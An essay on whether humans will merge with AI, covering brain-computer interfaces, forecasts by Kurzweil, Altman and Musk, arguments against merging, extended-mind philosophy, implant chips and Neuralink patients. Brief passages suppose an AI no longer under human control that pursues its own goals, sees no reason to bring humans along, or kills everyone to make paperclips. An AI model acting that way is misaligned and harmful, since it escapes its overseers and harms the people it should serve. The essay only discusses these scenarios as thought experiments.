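# Will Humans Merge with AI? The Arguments That They Will Not, and That AI Would Have Little Reason To

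## What merging with AI means and the case against it

Merging with AI means joining human brains to artificial intelligence so closely that the two work as one mind. Computer scientists and science-fiction writers have discussed the idea for more than sixty years. Well-known people in the technology industry, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of Neuralink and SpaceX, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, expect or hope that it will happen. They reason that machines will soon surpass human intelligence and that people can keep their place by merging with them.

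Some sceptics argue that people will not merge with AI, because a device inside the head offers little more than the same device outside it, and because a human part soon adds nothing to a stronger machine. Others argue that an AI far more capable than people would gain little from human brains, or from living tissue of any kind.

### How a brain-computer interface works

Most plans for merging depend on a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that records brain activity for a computer to use, stimulates the brain under a computer's control, or both. Recording is called reading, and stimulation is called writing.

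A computer can read brain activity because neurons, the brain's signalling cells, communicate through brief electrical pulses. A sensor picks up those pulses, or the blurred sum of many of them, and passes the signal to the computer. Software trained on earlier recordings links patterns of activity to the intentions they tend to accompany, such as moving a hand to the left. It turns each new pattern into a command, such as moving a cursor left, and the user watches the cursor and adjusts. To write to the brain, the computer triggers a small stimulus at a chosen spot, and the neurons there respond.

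Electrodes inside the brain are close to the cells they record, but implanting them requires surgery. Neuralink drills through the skull to do it, as Oreskovic (2026) explains in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*. Electroencephalography (EEG) avoids surgery by recording from outside the head. In *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay published by Hyperdimensional around the start of 2024, the policy writer Dean Ball describes EEG's strengths and limits. It is cheap and portable, and companies already sell EEG headbands that monitor fatigue in people who work with heavy machinery. But other electrical signals distort the recording, and activity deep in the brain is hard to pick up. Functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow in the brain, can do better. Researchers have used it to decode language that people thought but never spoke, but the scanners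 are too large to wear.

Subsense, a Californian start-up that Kurzweil joined as an adviser in September 2026, hopes to get close to neurons without surgery. The user would inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose, and a cap fitted with magnetic coils would use the particles to read neurons or stimulate them in chosen areas. According to Oreskovic, the company is still experimenting on mice, and the cap it has shown in public is a mock-up.

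The people who benefit from BCIs today are patients. Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019) reported that doctors and researchers were using them to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease and paralysis, and to let people move and even feel prosthetic limbs through the brain. It described implants for healthy people as far in the future. Seven years later, Subsense also plans to start with medical uses and eventually offer a consumer product.

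### Four meanings of merging

People use the word merging for at least four arrangements, and a good deal of the disagreement comes from sliding between them.

The loosest form of merging is the use of an outside tool. When someone types a question into a phone and reads the answer, information passes between brain and machine only through the eyes, ears and fingers. A person and an AI who work on a task this way form a human-AI team, which chess players call a centaur. Some authors count even this as merging. Altman wrote in his 2017 essay *The Merge* that people might merge with AI by plugging electrodes into their brains, or by all becoming very close friends with a chatbot.

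In light integration, a person's brain is linked directly to a computer and uses it as a tool, but still does its own thinking. Neuralink's patients are a clear example. They have spinal cord injuries and cannot move their limbs, and the implant lets them control a computer with their thoughts. It replaces the hand on the mouse, while the patient still decides what to write and to whom.

Deep integration, or merger in the full sense, joins a brain and an AI so closely that they think and act as one system. Nobody has built such a system. The standard example comes from Kurzweil, who expects in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) that nanotechnology will extend the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, with further layers of "virtual neurons in the cloud" that take part in the thinking itself. He expects the non-biological parts of a mind to supply thousands of times more capacity than the biological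 parts, even at an early stage. Deep integration differs from light integration in what a person would lose if the connection failed. A Neuralink patient would lose the use of a computer, whereas Kurzweil's enhanced person would lose most of their mind.

Uploading goes further still, copying the workings of a brain into a computer so that no living tissue remains in use. Kurzweil has suggested that people may one day transfer their memories and personality to a digital medium, which Publishers Weekly's review of *The Singularity Is Nearer* lists among the book's more mind-bending possibilities. An uploaded person need not have merged with anything, since the copy could go on living as a separate individual. Fiction often combines uploading with merging. In Greg Egan's short story "Closer", as retold in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026), two lovers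 swap bodies, map their brains onto each other and end as a single digital being.

The borders between these arrangements are not sharp. Ball expects the merge to be a spectrum rather than a single event or a yes-or-no choice. An implant could start by entering text, go on to finishing sentences, and end up supplying the thoughts. The distinctions still help explain why Altman's 2017 claim that the merge had already begun is compatible with a critic's claim that humans will probably never merge with AI. Altman was thinking of phones, while the critic is thinking of rewired brains.

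### How the idea developed

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider gave the first full statement of the idea in computing. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he took as his model the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can live without the other, and hoped that brains and computers would soon be "coupled together very tightly". He distinguished this partnership from older machines that merely extend an arm or an eye, and from automated systems in which people do the jobs that engineers could not automate.

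In the spring and summer of 1957, Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time was spent getting into a position to think: looking things up, plotting graphs and converting figures. Once, he took several hours to put the results of six experiments into comparable form, and then a few seconds to see what they showed. He wanted a machine to do the clerical work at the speed of conversation, while the human set the goals, proposed hypotheses and judged the results. He asked for time-shared computers, bigger and better organised memories, and improved languages and displays, all of which would stay outside the skull. In the terms used above, he was describing an outside tool and a very good human-AI team, and he expected even that to be an interim arrangement before machines took over most thinking.

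In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would soon create intelligence greater than human. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity, a point beyond which existing models of the world stop working, and saw four routes to it: a computer might become superhumanly intelligent; a large network might "wake up" together with its users; biologists might improve the human intellect; or interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that their users would count as superhuman.

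Vinge used the term "intelligence amplification" for the last of these routes and for computer networks. He thought it would probably be easier than building an AI from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest design problems in producing the human brain. His suggested projects ranged from human-computer teams at chess tournaments to direct links between nerves and silicon. He also proposed connecting simulated neural structures to the brains of animal embryos, because a brain might make better use of a link that was present as it grew. He had hoped to find that amplification was also safer than building an AI, but admitted that he had not.

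Kurzweil put dates on the idea. In 1999 he predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test by conversing in text so well that nobody could tell it from a person. In 2005 he added that the Singularity, which he defines as the point at which people expand their minds by merging with AI, would come around 2045. He bases the forecast on the price of computing, which has fallen exponentially for more than eighty years, through several changes of technology. In 2024 he estimated that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power, after inflation, as it had in 2005. He expects the first connections between the neocortex and the cloud in the 2030s, and he expects human intelligence to grow by a factor of millions by 2045.

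When Science Friday asked in June 2024 whether the merger might come earlier, Kurzweil kept to his prediction of 2045 (*'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil*, 2024). He also compared a brain connected to the cloud with a phone, saying that twenty years ago nobody thought they would carry one and now nobody goes out without it. His main complaint about phones is that they are slow, because people have to stop and type.

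The idea also spread from forecasters to people who build AI, such as Altman. He reported that guesses in Silicon Valley for the year of the merge mostly fell between 2025 and 2075, but he thought the merge was gradual, with no single date, and had been under way for some time. In his view, phones already controlled what people did and when, social media feeds determined how they felt, and search engines determined what they thought. People were also improving the algorithms that were changing them. He saw two ways forward. Humanity could serve as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade into a side branch of evolution, or it could work out what a successful merge looks like.

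Altman returned to the theme in a 2025 blog post, reported in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*, which repeats that "the merge happens slowly". In January 2026 OpenAI led an investment in Merge Labs, Altman's own BCI company. The blog post *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026) treats the deal as the commercial sequel to his 2017 essay. His public language has also softened. The Nation (2026) contrasted the essay with his May 2026 statement that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people" and does not want to build entities that replace them.

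Musk used the bootloader image before Altman did. A bootloader is a small program that prepares a computer at startup, loads the operating system, and then has no further role. Digital superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. According to Ginevra Davis's essay *The Silicon Man* in Arena Magazine, Musk wrote on Twitter on 3 August 2014 that he hoped humans were not just the biological bootloader for digital superintelligence, but that it looked increasingly probable that they were. He repeated the thought on 2 April 2025 without saying he hoped otherwise. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported that he recast the idea in early October 2026, saying that humanity's success could involve spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, though he remained concerned about AI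 safety.

A bootloader hands control to the operating system and does not merge with it. For both men, then, the image describes what happens if merging fails or never takes place. Musk too has called an effective merger with AI the best case, in a remark collected at organism.earth.

### The reasons for merging

Musk argues for merging because he fears that if AI passes human intelligence and people stay as they are, the species will lose its say in what happens next, and may lose more than that. He proposes a faster connection between people and machines because, according to ITPro's *Elon Musk*, he thinks people take in and give out data far more slowly than machines do. In the interview behind Axios' *Elon Musk*, he also said that a link for everybody would keep governments and large corporations from monopolizing intelligence.

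Ball reaches a similar view from a gentler starting point. He imagines every person commanding a staff of AI assistants that grows from ten to a thousand and beyond, and asks how anyone could keep up with a world that busy. In Hyperdimensional, Ball concludes that augmenting the brain is probably the only way. This might require comparatively little merging. Ball thinks that devices worn outside the skull might be enough, or even a breakthrough in ordinary screens and controls.

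Altman argues that a merge would prevent conflict between humans and AI. He expects two species to come into conflict if both want something only one can have, which in this case is the position of dominant species on Earth and beyond. A merge would put them on one team whose members all care about one another's well-being. Kurzweil similarly argues that an AI wired into the neocortex stops being a competitor and becomes an extension of the person. A better keyboard would not be enough, because a faster connection would still leave humans and machines as separate parties. The argument therefore needs either deep integration or some other way of giving them the same interests. Altman's friendly chatbot would have to work in the second way.

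The remaining reason for merging is that if something more intelligent is going to inherit the world, it would be better for it to grow out of humanity than to be built from nothing in a laboratory, because it would then carry human memories and values. This idea was central to the best outcome Vinge could imagine, in which "humans themselves would become their own successors" and knowledge of their roots would temper any injustice they did.

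Vinge acknowledged that evolution has taught humans to treat competition as deadly, and that a creature built without that history might be kinder than an enhanced human. He also acknowledged that a mind that lives and grows for long enough may lose all fellow-feeling with the person it began as. If a person merely uses a clever machine, the machine is the only successor, so Vinge's hope depends on deep integration or uploading.

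### The six premises of the case against

*Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), by the psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten, is the best-known short reply to all this, though merging is only part of its subject. It begins with a quarrel between Musk and Google co-founder Larry Page, who called Musk a "specieist" at Musk's birthday party in 2015 for preferring humans to future digital life. Alexander asks what a future that belonged to AIs would have to be like for a human to accept it, and describes two extremes. In the good one, AIs resemble people but are cleverer, and some merge with humans into cyborgs. Together they settle the galaxy and continue art, science and political squabbles in forms nobody alive today could follow. The bad extreme is an AI with no inner life, whose only aim is to make paperclips, killing everyone and turning the galaxy into paperclips.

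Alexander expects something in between, which would be better or worse depending on whether the AIs are conscious, exist as distinct individuals, and care about art, science and philosophy, and on whether humans and AIs merge. He argues that people would be right to resist an advanced alien fleet that came to kill them and take the Earth's resources, and he would accept AI successors most readily if they did not try to replace humanity by force. He thinks producing acceptable successors will take deliberate work.

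Of these questions, Alexander feels most confident about merging, and his answer is "not by default". He predicts that humans will not merge with AI if nobody makes a special effort to bring it about, but he does not claim that a merger is impossible. His argument has four premises.

1. People do not build a tool into their bodies when holding it works as well. In thousands of years of invention, Alexander observes, humans have not merged with swords, guns, cars or laptops. Want of skill is not the explanation, since surgeons could implant a sword or a gun in somebody's arm if anyone wished it. It is simply a terrible idea. The condition about holding the tool matters, because a device that can do its job only inside the body falls outside the premise.

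2. An interface adds little to the same tool outside the head. Alexander's example is a calculator in the brain. Its owner thinks "add 7 + 5" and the answer arrives, which is not much better than having the calculator in the hand. The comparison keeps the tool the same and changes only the connection. However impressive an AI may be, its powers do not count in favour of an implant if a person can get them from a screen.

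3. Deep integration would change the brain so much that the person may not survive it. To get from the calculator to a merger, Alexander thinks, someone would have to rewire every section of the brain, until it was "unclear in what sense it's still your brain at all". Survival here is a matter of identity and not of health. The patient's body might come through the operation perfectly well, and there would still be a question about who had woken up.

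4. Once AI is strong enough, the human part adds nothing, and that point comes before deep integration is possible. There are two claims here, and the argument needs both. Alexander bases the claim that humans stop adding anything on chess, where teams of grandmasters and computers beat computers alone for about ten years and then lost their advantage. The other claim is about timing. He allows that AI in general might pass through a similar period, in which cyborgs outdo both humans and machines, but thinks it will be over by the time anyone knows how to make a cyborg of the required sort.

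The one exception he allows is that a few eccentric rich people might try to merge in the very far future, after AIs have solved the technical problems. The operation would leave them "slightly less far behind the AIs than everyone else" rather than make them a master race.

All four premises concern what people would want and what they would get from merging. An AI that humans no longer controlled would also have a part in the decision, but Alexander's essay does not discuss whether it would want to merge. Two further premises, which draw on other authors, address that question.

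5. Joining with humans is not the best way for an AI to reach its goals. Hudson (2017), in *We're not in the merge*, a reply to Altman, noticed that Altman's picture "assumes the machines will want to bring us with them". Premise 5 denies the assumption, at least where the AI's motive is an instrumental reason, that is, a reason to do something because it serves another goal. An AI whose makers had taught it to value human company for its own sake would be a different case. Vinge had written in the same spirit in 1993, when he remarked that a machine far beyond human intelligence would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

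6. Living tissue is not a better substrate for an AI than the hardware it already has. A substrate is the physical material in which a mind runs, such as neurons or silicon chips. Davis, in Arena Magazine, describes a digital superintelligence as a mind "unencumbered by biological embodiment", which could in theory be millions of times as intelligent as a person or more. Kurzweil's figures for speed point in the same direction, though he uses them to argue for merging: several hundred cycles a second for neural processing, and several billion for digital technology. The premise is a comparison, and so it takes more than the common view that minds can exist outside biology, on which Vinge found general agreement at a workshop on machine intelligence in 1992. A mind might run on silicon and still run better, or more cheaply, on cells. If it would not, an AI has no reason to want a human brain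 for the material. Uploading is untouched by this premise, because an uploaded person has no tissue left to offer.

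## Whether people already merge with their tools

The case against merging starts from the history of tools. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander does not explain why implanting a sword or a gun would be a terrible idea, but the reasons are clear. Someone who holds a tool can put it down, swap it for a better one, send it away for repair or lend it to a neighbour. Someone with a sword grafted to their forearm can do none of these things, and the sword gets in the way of everyday tasks such as eating.

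If this is why people keep tools outside the body, we would expect them to accept implants when an external device can't do the job and mostly refuse them when one can.

### Medical implants

Many people do carry machines inside them. In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, the philosopher Torres (2026) mentions pacemakers, brain electrodes that ease the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, and cochlear implants. All restore a function that illness or injury has damaged. A pacemaker sends electrical pulses to a heart that beats too slowly. A hospital can pace a heart from outside for a short time, but nobody could live an ordinary life that way. Deep brain stimulation acts on the circuits that produce a patient's tremor, so the electrodes have to reach them. Drugs treat the same symptoms, and doctors usually suggest surgery only once the drugs no longer work well enough.

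A hearing aid only makes sounds louder, which is little use to someone whose inner ear has stopped responding to them. A cochlear implant stimulates the auditory nerve directly. In the usual design, engineers implant only the part that has to reach the nerve. The microphone and sound processor stay outside the body, as most tools do, so the user can take them off at night, change the battery and eventually fit a newer model.

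Contact lenses also correct a defect, but glasses would too, so people who choose lenses for sport or for their looks accept closer contact with a device than they need. They give up very little, since they take the lenses out every evening.

The contraceptive implant is harder to fit into Alexander's picture. It is a small rod under the skin of the upper arm that releases a hormone for years. Its users are mostly healthy, and it gives them a control over fertility that their bodies never had. A pill can deliver a similar hormone, but many choose the rod because a pill works only if they remember to take it. Being built in is the advantage, because the implant works without anyone's attention. Alexander's examples, such as a sword or a laptop, are useful only while someone is using them. Even a calculator in the head requires its owner to think of the sum. His premise still holds if "works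 as well" includes the trouble of remembering and carrying a tool, but it then allows for an implant that does something valuable all day without prompting.

### Microchips under the skin

The microchips that some Swedes have implanted in their hands are a cleaner test, because a plastic card does the same job. The chip sits in a glass capsule 2 millimetres wide and 12 long, which a piercer injects between the thumb and index finger. *The Swedish Microchipping Phenomenon* (Petersén, 2019) reports that it can open doors, release documents from an office printer, admit the wearer to some gyms and serve as a ticket on the state railway for members of its loyalty scheme. *A Small Step for a Startup. A Giant Leap for the Biochip?* (Walt, 2019) describes people in Gothenburg lining up for an injection from Jowan Österlund, the founder of the chip company Biohax.

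Estimates of how many people have a chip implant vary. Petersén counts about 5,500 between 2014 and 2018, while Billing (2019), in *Human chipping*, puts the number at around 3,500. A co-founder of Chipster, another firm that inserts the chips, told EUfactcheck for *Microchips are getting under the skin of thousands in Sweden* that the total was about 6,000. Even the highest figure is less than one in a thousand of Sweden's ten million people. The co-founder also said that interest had fallen since its peak between 2014 and 2016, when the chips were new and the press was writing about them. This statement carries some weight because a firm in this business has reason to report growth.

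Disgust does not seem to explain why so few people have chip implants. Petersén found Swedish attitudes neutral, fascinated or plainly positive, and describes a leading politician who had a chip inserted in front of a television camera in 2017. Part of the reason is that most Swedes did not know the practice existed, but many who did had little use for a chip. Billing accepted a free one in 2017, got a large bruise, and two years later had never used it. Billing's phone at the time could not connect to it, and the virtual-reality centre that had offered the implant never got its access system to work.

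Others were glad to have their chips. Alexander Huber, who ran the travel company Tui in the Nordic countries, told Billing that he was always losing his badges and now used only his hand to get into the office. Eighty colleagues followed him within weeks, and about a fifth of Tui's Nordic staff ended up with a chip. Some 50 employees of Three Square Market, a vending-machine company in Wisconsin, agreed to chips for buying snacks and logging in to computers, according to the World Economic Forum's *Thousands of Swedish people are swapping ID cards for microchips* (2018). So a fair number of healthy people will accept an implant when their employer offers it and they can use it every day. Like users of the contraceptive rod, Huber valued having something he could not forget or leave at home.

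An implanted chip's software can improve, but upgrading the hardware means removing the chip and implanting another. Billing later saw a chip that could make payments but doubted having the courage to get it, because it was more than four times the size. Patrick Mesterton, whose Stockholm innovation centre Epicenter had helped start the trend with after-work chip parties, thought iris scanning might make implants obsolete before they became mainstream.

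The firms carried on, but on a small scale. Österlund was still running Biohax in August 2020, when *The growing trend of human microchipping* (2020) put the number of chipped people at 5,000 to 6,000. Hannes Sjöblad and two partners launched an implant company called DSruptive in 2018, and the next year he told Billing that paying by hand "is not going to change much". By January 2022, DSruptive had several thousand users and was promoting implants as a source of health data, according to Magnusson (2022) in *DSruptive’s human chip implants can give millions of people direct access*. Measuring what happens inside the body is a more promising use for an implant than replacing keys and tickets, which work well outside it, although fitness bands already do some of that measuring from the wrist.

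Kevin Warwick, an English engineer, went further than the Swedes, and earlier. On 24 August 1998 he had a transmitter put under his skin that operated doors, lights and heaters as he approached them, mainly to learn what his body would tolerate. On 14 March 2002 surgeons in Oxford connected an array of 100 electrodes to the median nerve in his left wrist. The implant could use only 25 of them at a time, far fewer than the number of signals in the nerve, but this was enough for a robot arm to mimic the movements of his own. He controlled the robot arm in Reading over the internet from Columbia University in New York and received feedback from sensors in its fingertips. He also connected the implant to ultrasonic sensors on a baseball cap, which gave him a sense that humans do not have. In another experiment his wife had a simpler array implanted, and the two exchanged signals between their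 nervous systems. Tests on his hand found no measurable harm.

Warwick was healthy and wanted to become more than human, so he is an exception to the rule that implants only repair. But he is much weaker evidence of what people in general will do, because he was running a research project and used a nerve in his arm rather than his brain. He could have steered the robot arm with a glove. The ultrasonic sense is more interesting, though a cap that vibrated against the scalp might also have conveyed distance. The Swedes who came after him adopted the door-opening chip of 1998 but not the nerve implant of 2002.

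### The claim that people are cyborgs already

Some of Alexander's critics think people have already merged with things outside their bodies. Nelson (2024), replying to him the next day in *Merging with Artificial General Intelligences*, accepts that few people have joined their bodies to machines for non-medical reasons, but argues that their brains have merged with their surroundings. For example, someone who cannot say where a museum is may know as soon as they see a map. Nelson counts an outside thing as merged with the mind if a mental function suffers when that thing is gone. By that test, merging with an advanced AI would differ from existing habits only in degree. Halpin (2022), in *The Co-Evolution of the Extended Mind and the Internet*, likewise holds that smartphones have made people cyborgs without brain implants.

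Torres agrees that people are already merging with their tools, and deplores it. Torres traces the merging back to the stone tools of *Homo habilis* and argues that students who hand their thinking to chatbots are adding AI to their cognitive systems, alongside brain structures such as the hippocampus. If the AI suddenly became unavailable, Torres writes, they might experience "a serious if reversible form of brain damage". When Torres asked a class of 350 whether they knew of a classmate who had used a chatbot to produce an entire assignment, two-thirds raised their hands. That is weak evidence of how many students do it, because many of them could have been thinking of the same person, but the habit is common. Torres distinguishes tools that help people and leave them human from a merge that would replace them with something else, and regards present habits as a small step towards that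 replacement.

Nelson's test is too generous. A window cleaner's work suffers when someone takes the ladder away, but nobody thinks the cleaner has merged with the ladder. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers offered a stricter account. They start from the computer game Tetris, in which a player has to judge whether a falling shape will fit a gap. They cite David Kirsh and Paul Maglio's estimate that rotating the shape mentally takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Rotating it on the screen takes about 300, including the time to select the button. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player with a neural implant that rotates the shape as fast as the button does. They argue that if the implant's work counts as thinking, so does the button's, unless being inside the skull makes a difference, and whether it does is the question at issue.

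Clark and Chalmers extend the argument from thinking to belief with the example of two people going to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries, so he looks up the address and walks there too. People would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the entry guides his actions just as Inga's memory guides hers. If the notebook had said 51st Street, he would have gone there instead, even though nothing inside his head would have been different.

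Clark and Chalmers count a notebook as part of its owner's mind only under certain conditions. Otto almost always consults his when it is relevant, can easily get at the information, and automatically accepts what he finds. He also consciously endorsed the information in the past, which is why it is in the notebook, though Clark and Chalmers are less sure that this last condition is necessary. A guidebook he consulted once would not qualify. They do not require perfect access, since Inga loses access to her memory when she is asleep or drunk.

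In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought the internet was likely to fail several of their conditions for being part of a person's mind, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, quick with them and trusting. Billions of people now carry the internet on a phone. The phone's contacts and calendar meet the conditions about as well as Otto's notebook does, because the owner put the entries there and acts on them without question. A chatbot meets them less well, because it gives answers that the user has not previously endorsed and is sometimes wrong. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that a person who uses a language model well does not accept its output automatically, so the model is "consulted, not extended". Oddly, this implies that a student who submits a chatbot's essay unread comes closer to having the chatbot as part of their mind than a researcher who checks every line.

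Clark has been more welcoming to AI. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), he argued in a 2025 paper that generative AI can in principle be part of an extended mind, and asked users to practise "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning care about which mental work they hand over. Such care is in tension with automatic trust, but a person can have both by checking a system thoroughly for one kind of task and then relying on it for that task alone, as people do with a calculator.

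Clark also does not count everything that depends on an outside resource as an extended mind. In *ChatGPT, extended* (2025), Smart, Clowes and Clark describe Digital Andy, a language model they linked to a searchable store of 58 of Clark's publications. When a user asks a question, the program finds the passages closest to it in meaning and passes them to the model along with the question. They conclude that Digital Andy does not qualify as an extended system, even though the store seems to serve the model as Otto's notebook serves Otto.

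### The objection that coupling is not enough

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, the philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa reject the whole approach. They open with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They accuse Clark of a fallacy, concluding that a thing is part of a thinker's mind because it interacts closely with the thinker. The nerve cells that lead into a muscle are coupled to it and make it contract, but they are not part of the muscle. In their view, whether a thing is part of a mind depends on the kind of process that goes on inside it.

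Their own criterion is that thinking must involve non-derived content, meaning that does not depend on a convention. The words "53rd Street" in Otto's notebook refer to a street because English speakers use them that way, while Inga's memory of the street needs no such agreement. They also argue that brains and gadgets process information on different principles, and offer as evidence that phones and computers cannot handle language or recognise faces across a range of conditions, as brains can. AI now lets phones do both, so this evidence no longer holds, though the difference in principles may remain.

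Ink in a notebook plainly has no meaning of its own, but philosophers can seriously ask whether a language model's internal states do. If they do, the model would be doing some thinking by this criterion, but it might be a second thinker whom the user consults, no more a part of the user than a colleague is. Clark and Chalmers would not accept that being a separate thinker rules out being part of the user, because they allow that one partner in a very interdependent couple could hold some of the other's beliefs.

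Defenders of the extended mind deny committing the fallacy. They argue, as in the Tetris case, that the outside process does the same work as an inner one that everybody would call thinking, which is a stronger claim than that the two are connected. Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread* (this Adams is Zed, not Fred), defend the extended mind on this point, but add that thinking spreads across a person and a device only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for what it means. *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) argues that if an AI assistant and its user adapt to each other, if the assistant does the work of the mental function it replaces, and if the two are causally coupled, then a doubter must either name what is still missing or give up functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role. Adams and Aizawa would answer that non-derived content is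 missing.

Some practical consequences do not depend on who is right. Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* discusses what it means to pay monthly rent on part of one's mind and find adverts in it. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that cutting people off from an AI they reason with needs a proportionate justification even if the AI is only a scaffold for their thinking.

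### Two senses of merging

Much of this disagreement comes from using "merge" in two senses, as with Altman's 2017 claim that the merge had begun. Alexander means putting tools into the body, while Nelson, Halpin and Torres mean that people's thinking depends on things outside the body. A commuter who depends on a phone but would never have it implanted has merged only in the second sense.

The theory of the extended mind helps Alexander in one respect. Clark and Chalmers consider people who always carry a pocket calculator or have one implanted, and they treat the two cases alike because the calculator would be there when needed in both. This fits Alexander's own use of the calculator. If a device can become part of the mind while it stays in a pocket, people who want it to be part of their mind don't need an operation.

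Philosophers still disagree about whether a chatbot that someone relies on every day is part of that person's mind or only a very good aid to it, but hardly any forecast about implants depends on the answer. The forecast does depend on whether relying on outside tools leads people to put them inside their bodies. Torres sees today's reliance on chatbots as a step in that direction, and Nelson sees a single scale with no natural stopping place. The history of tools suggests that there is a stopping place at the skin. Phones became indispensable without being implanted, and very few Swedes got a chip implant when one the size of a grain of rice was cheaply available. The exceptions are devices that have to be inside the body to work, or that work better there because nobody has to think about them. An AI implant would have to offer a healthy person one of those advantages.

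## Whether healthy people would accept a brain implant

A healthy person can already use AI on a phone, so the gain from an implant is only what it adds to the best external device. The person has to weigh that gain against the risk of surgery, the trouble of upkeep, the likelihood that a better implant will come out within a few years, and some loss of privacy and control.

A paralysed person faces much the same drawbacks but may have good reason to accept them. Most devices outside the body need hands or a voice, and those that don't are slow and tiring to use, so an implant could more easily improve on them.

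### Noland Arbaugh and the loose threads

Noland Arbaugh was the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. Ashlee Vance's *The Merge*, a profile in LIFE Magazine, describes how an accident at a lake in 2016, just after he finished college, paralysed him from the neck down. He used a computer by tapping the screen with a stick held in his mouth. When a friend rang to tell him about Neuralink's trial, he hesitated, but the prospect of sending messages, shopping and playing video games again persuaded him. He also hoped the research would help other people, and he loved the idea of becoming a cyborg. His one worry about the operation was how much it would hurt his mother if something went wrong.

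On 28 January 2024 a surgeon in Phoenix removed a circle of skull from Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first patient, and the company's robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. He was soon moving a cursor by thought. Over the following weeks, many of the threads slipped out of the brain tissue. Neuralink disclosed the problem in May 2024, and journalists reported that month that about 15 per cent of the threads were still in place. Arbaugh lost much of his control over the cursor until engineers rewrote the software to get more out of the electrodes that still worked. Neuralink said he then did better than he had at the start. The company changed its surgical technique for the second patient and said that his threads had stayed in place.

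Even with most of its threads loose, the implant was more useful to Arbaugh than a mouth stick. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page quotes him as saying that he found work through the implant. A company chooses which patients to quote, but the benefit is easy to believe. A healthy person whose implant failed in the same way would have undergone brain surgery for a device slower than a mouse.

### Who has an implant now

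On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that more than 30 people had taken part in its research and that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved its first pivotal trial, the late-stage study a company needs before it can apply to sell a device. The approval allows Neuralink to run the study but not to market the implant. The trial may be open to people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. According to Silverman, in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, the company did not state how many people it would recruit or how long the study would last. Dent (2026) also reported the approval in *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*.

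Synchron, Neuralink's best-known rival, avoids opening the skull. Doctors thread a mesh tube through a blood vessel until it sits in a vein beside the motor cortex. According to Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026), the procedure resembles fitting an ordinary stent, but the device picks up a coarser signal because its first model has 16 electrodes, compared with 1,024 in Neuralink's. Synchron implanted the device in ten people in two early trials, four in Australia and six in the United States. In November 2025 it raised $200 million for a pivotal trial, which it hoped to begin in 2026. In a company video from August 2025, Mark Jackson, a patient with ALS, opens apps and writes text on an iPad without using his hands, voice or eyes.

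Will Biederman, who designed the chip in Neuralink's first implants and now runs a competitor, puts the total for all companies and universities at around a hundred people, according to Constantin (2026), *'The pieces are finally in place'*. k4i's *Neural Implants*, an anonymous blog post, cites a lower figure of fewer than 70 from an April 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). The same post says more than 200,000 people have deep brain stimulators, which do not decode what anyone is thinking.

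Neuralink's active trials are for people with quadriplegia or severe speech impairment, and a planned one is for people with severe vision loss. None is for healthy people, so there is no direct evidence yet of whether they would accept an implant. Approval for ALS would not settle whether the device is worth its risks to someone who can type. But American doctors are allowed to use an approved device for purposes the FDA never reviewed, so a willing surgeon might then find healthy customers.

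### Living with the device afterwards

A buyer of an implant also depends on the company that made it, as users of the Argus II learned. Second Sight, a Californian firm, sold this artificial retina to people blinded by an inherited eye disease. A camera on the user's glasses sent images to a processor on a belt, which passed signals to 60 electrodes inside the eye. The user saw flashes and patches of light, enough to make out a doorway or a kerb. About 350 people worldwide received one of the company's implants.

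Second Sight stopped making the Argus II, its retinal implant for blind people, in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020, when it nearly went out of business. IEEE Spectrum traced some of the users in 2022 and found that they could no longer rely on the company for repairs or spare parts. When a processor broke, its owner had to find another. Users could not replace the implant as easily as a phone, because removing it meant another operation. Leaving it in could complicate a medical scan. Some users thought the years of partial sight were worth having, but a healthy person would gain much less for the same trouble.

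The problem of supporting people with implants over the long term has no general solution yet. GAO's *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024) lists it among the open questions, along with what insurers will cover and who owns the data.

A successful company also gives people a reason to wait, because it keeps improving its product. Vance points out that Arbaugh, as the first to be implanted, was bound to get the worst device Neuralink would ever make. Arbaugh had already waited eight years and had little reason to wait longer. A healthy person loses almost nothing by waiting for the next model, and the same will be true when that model arrives. Upgrading the electrodes or the microchip would require another operation, so even an enthusiast has a reason to wait until progress slows.

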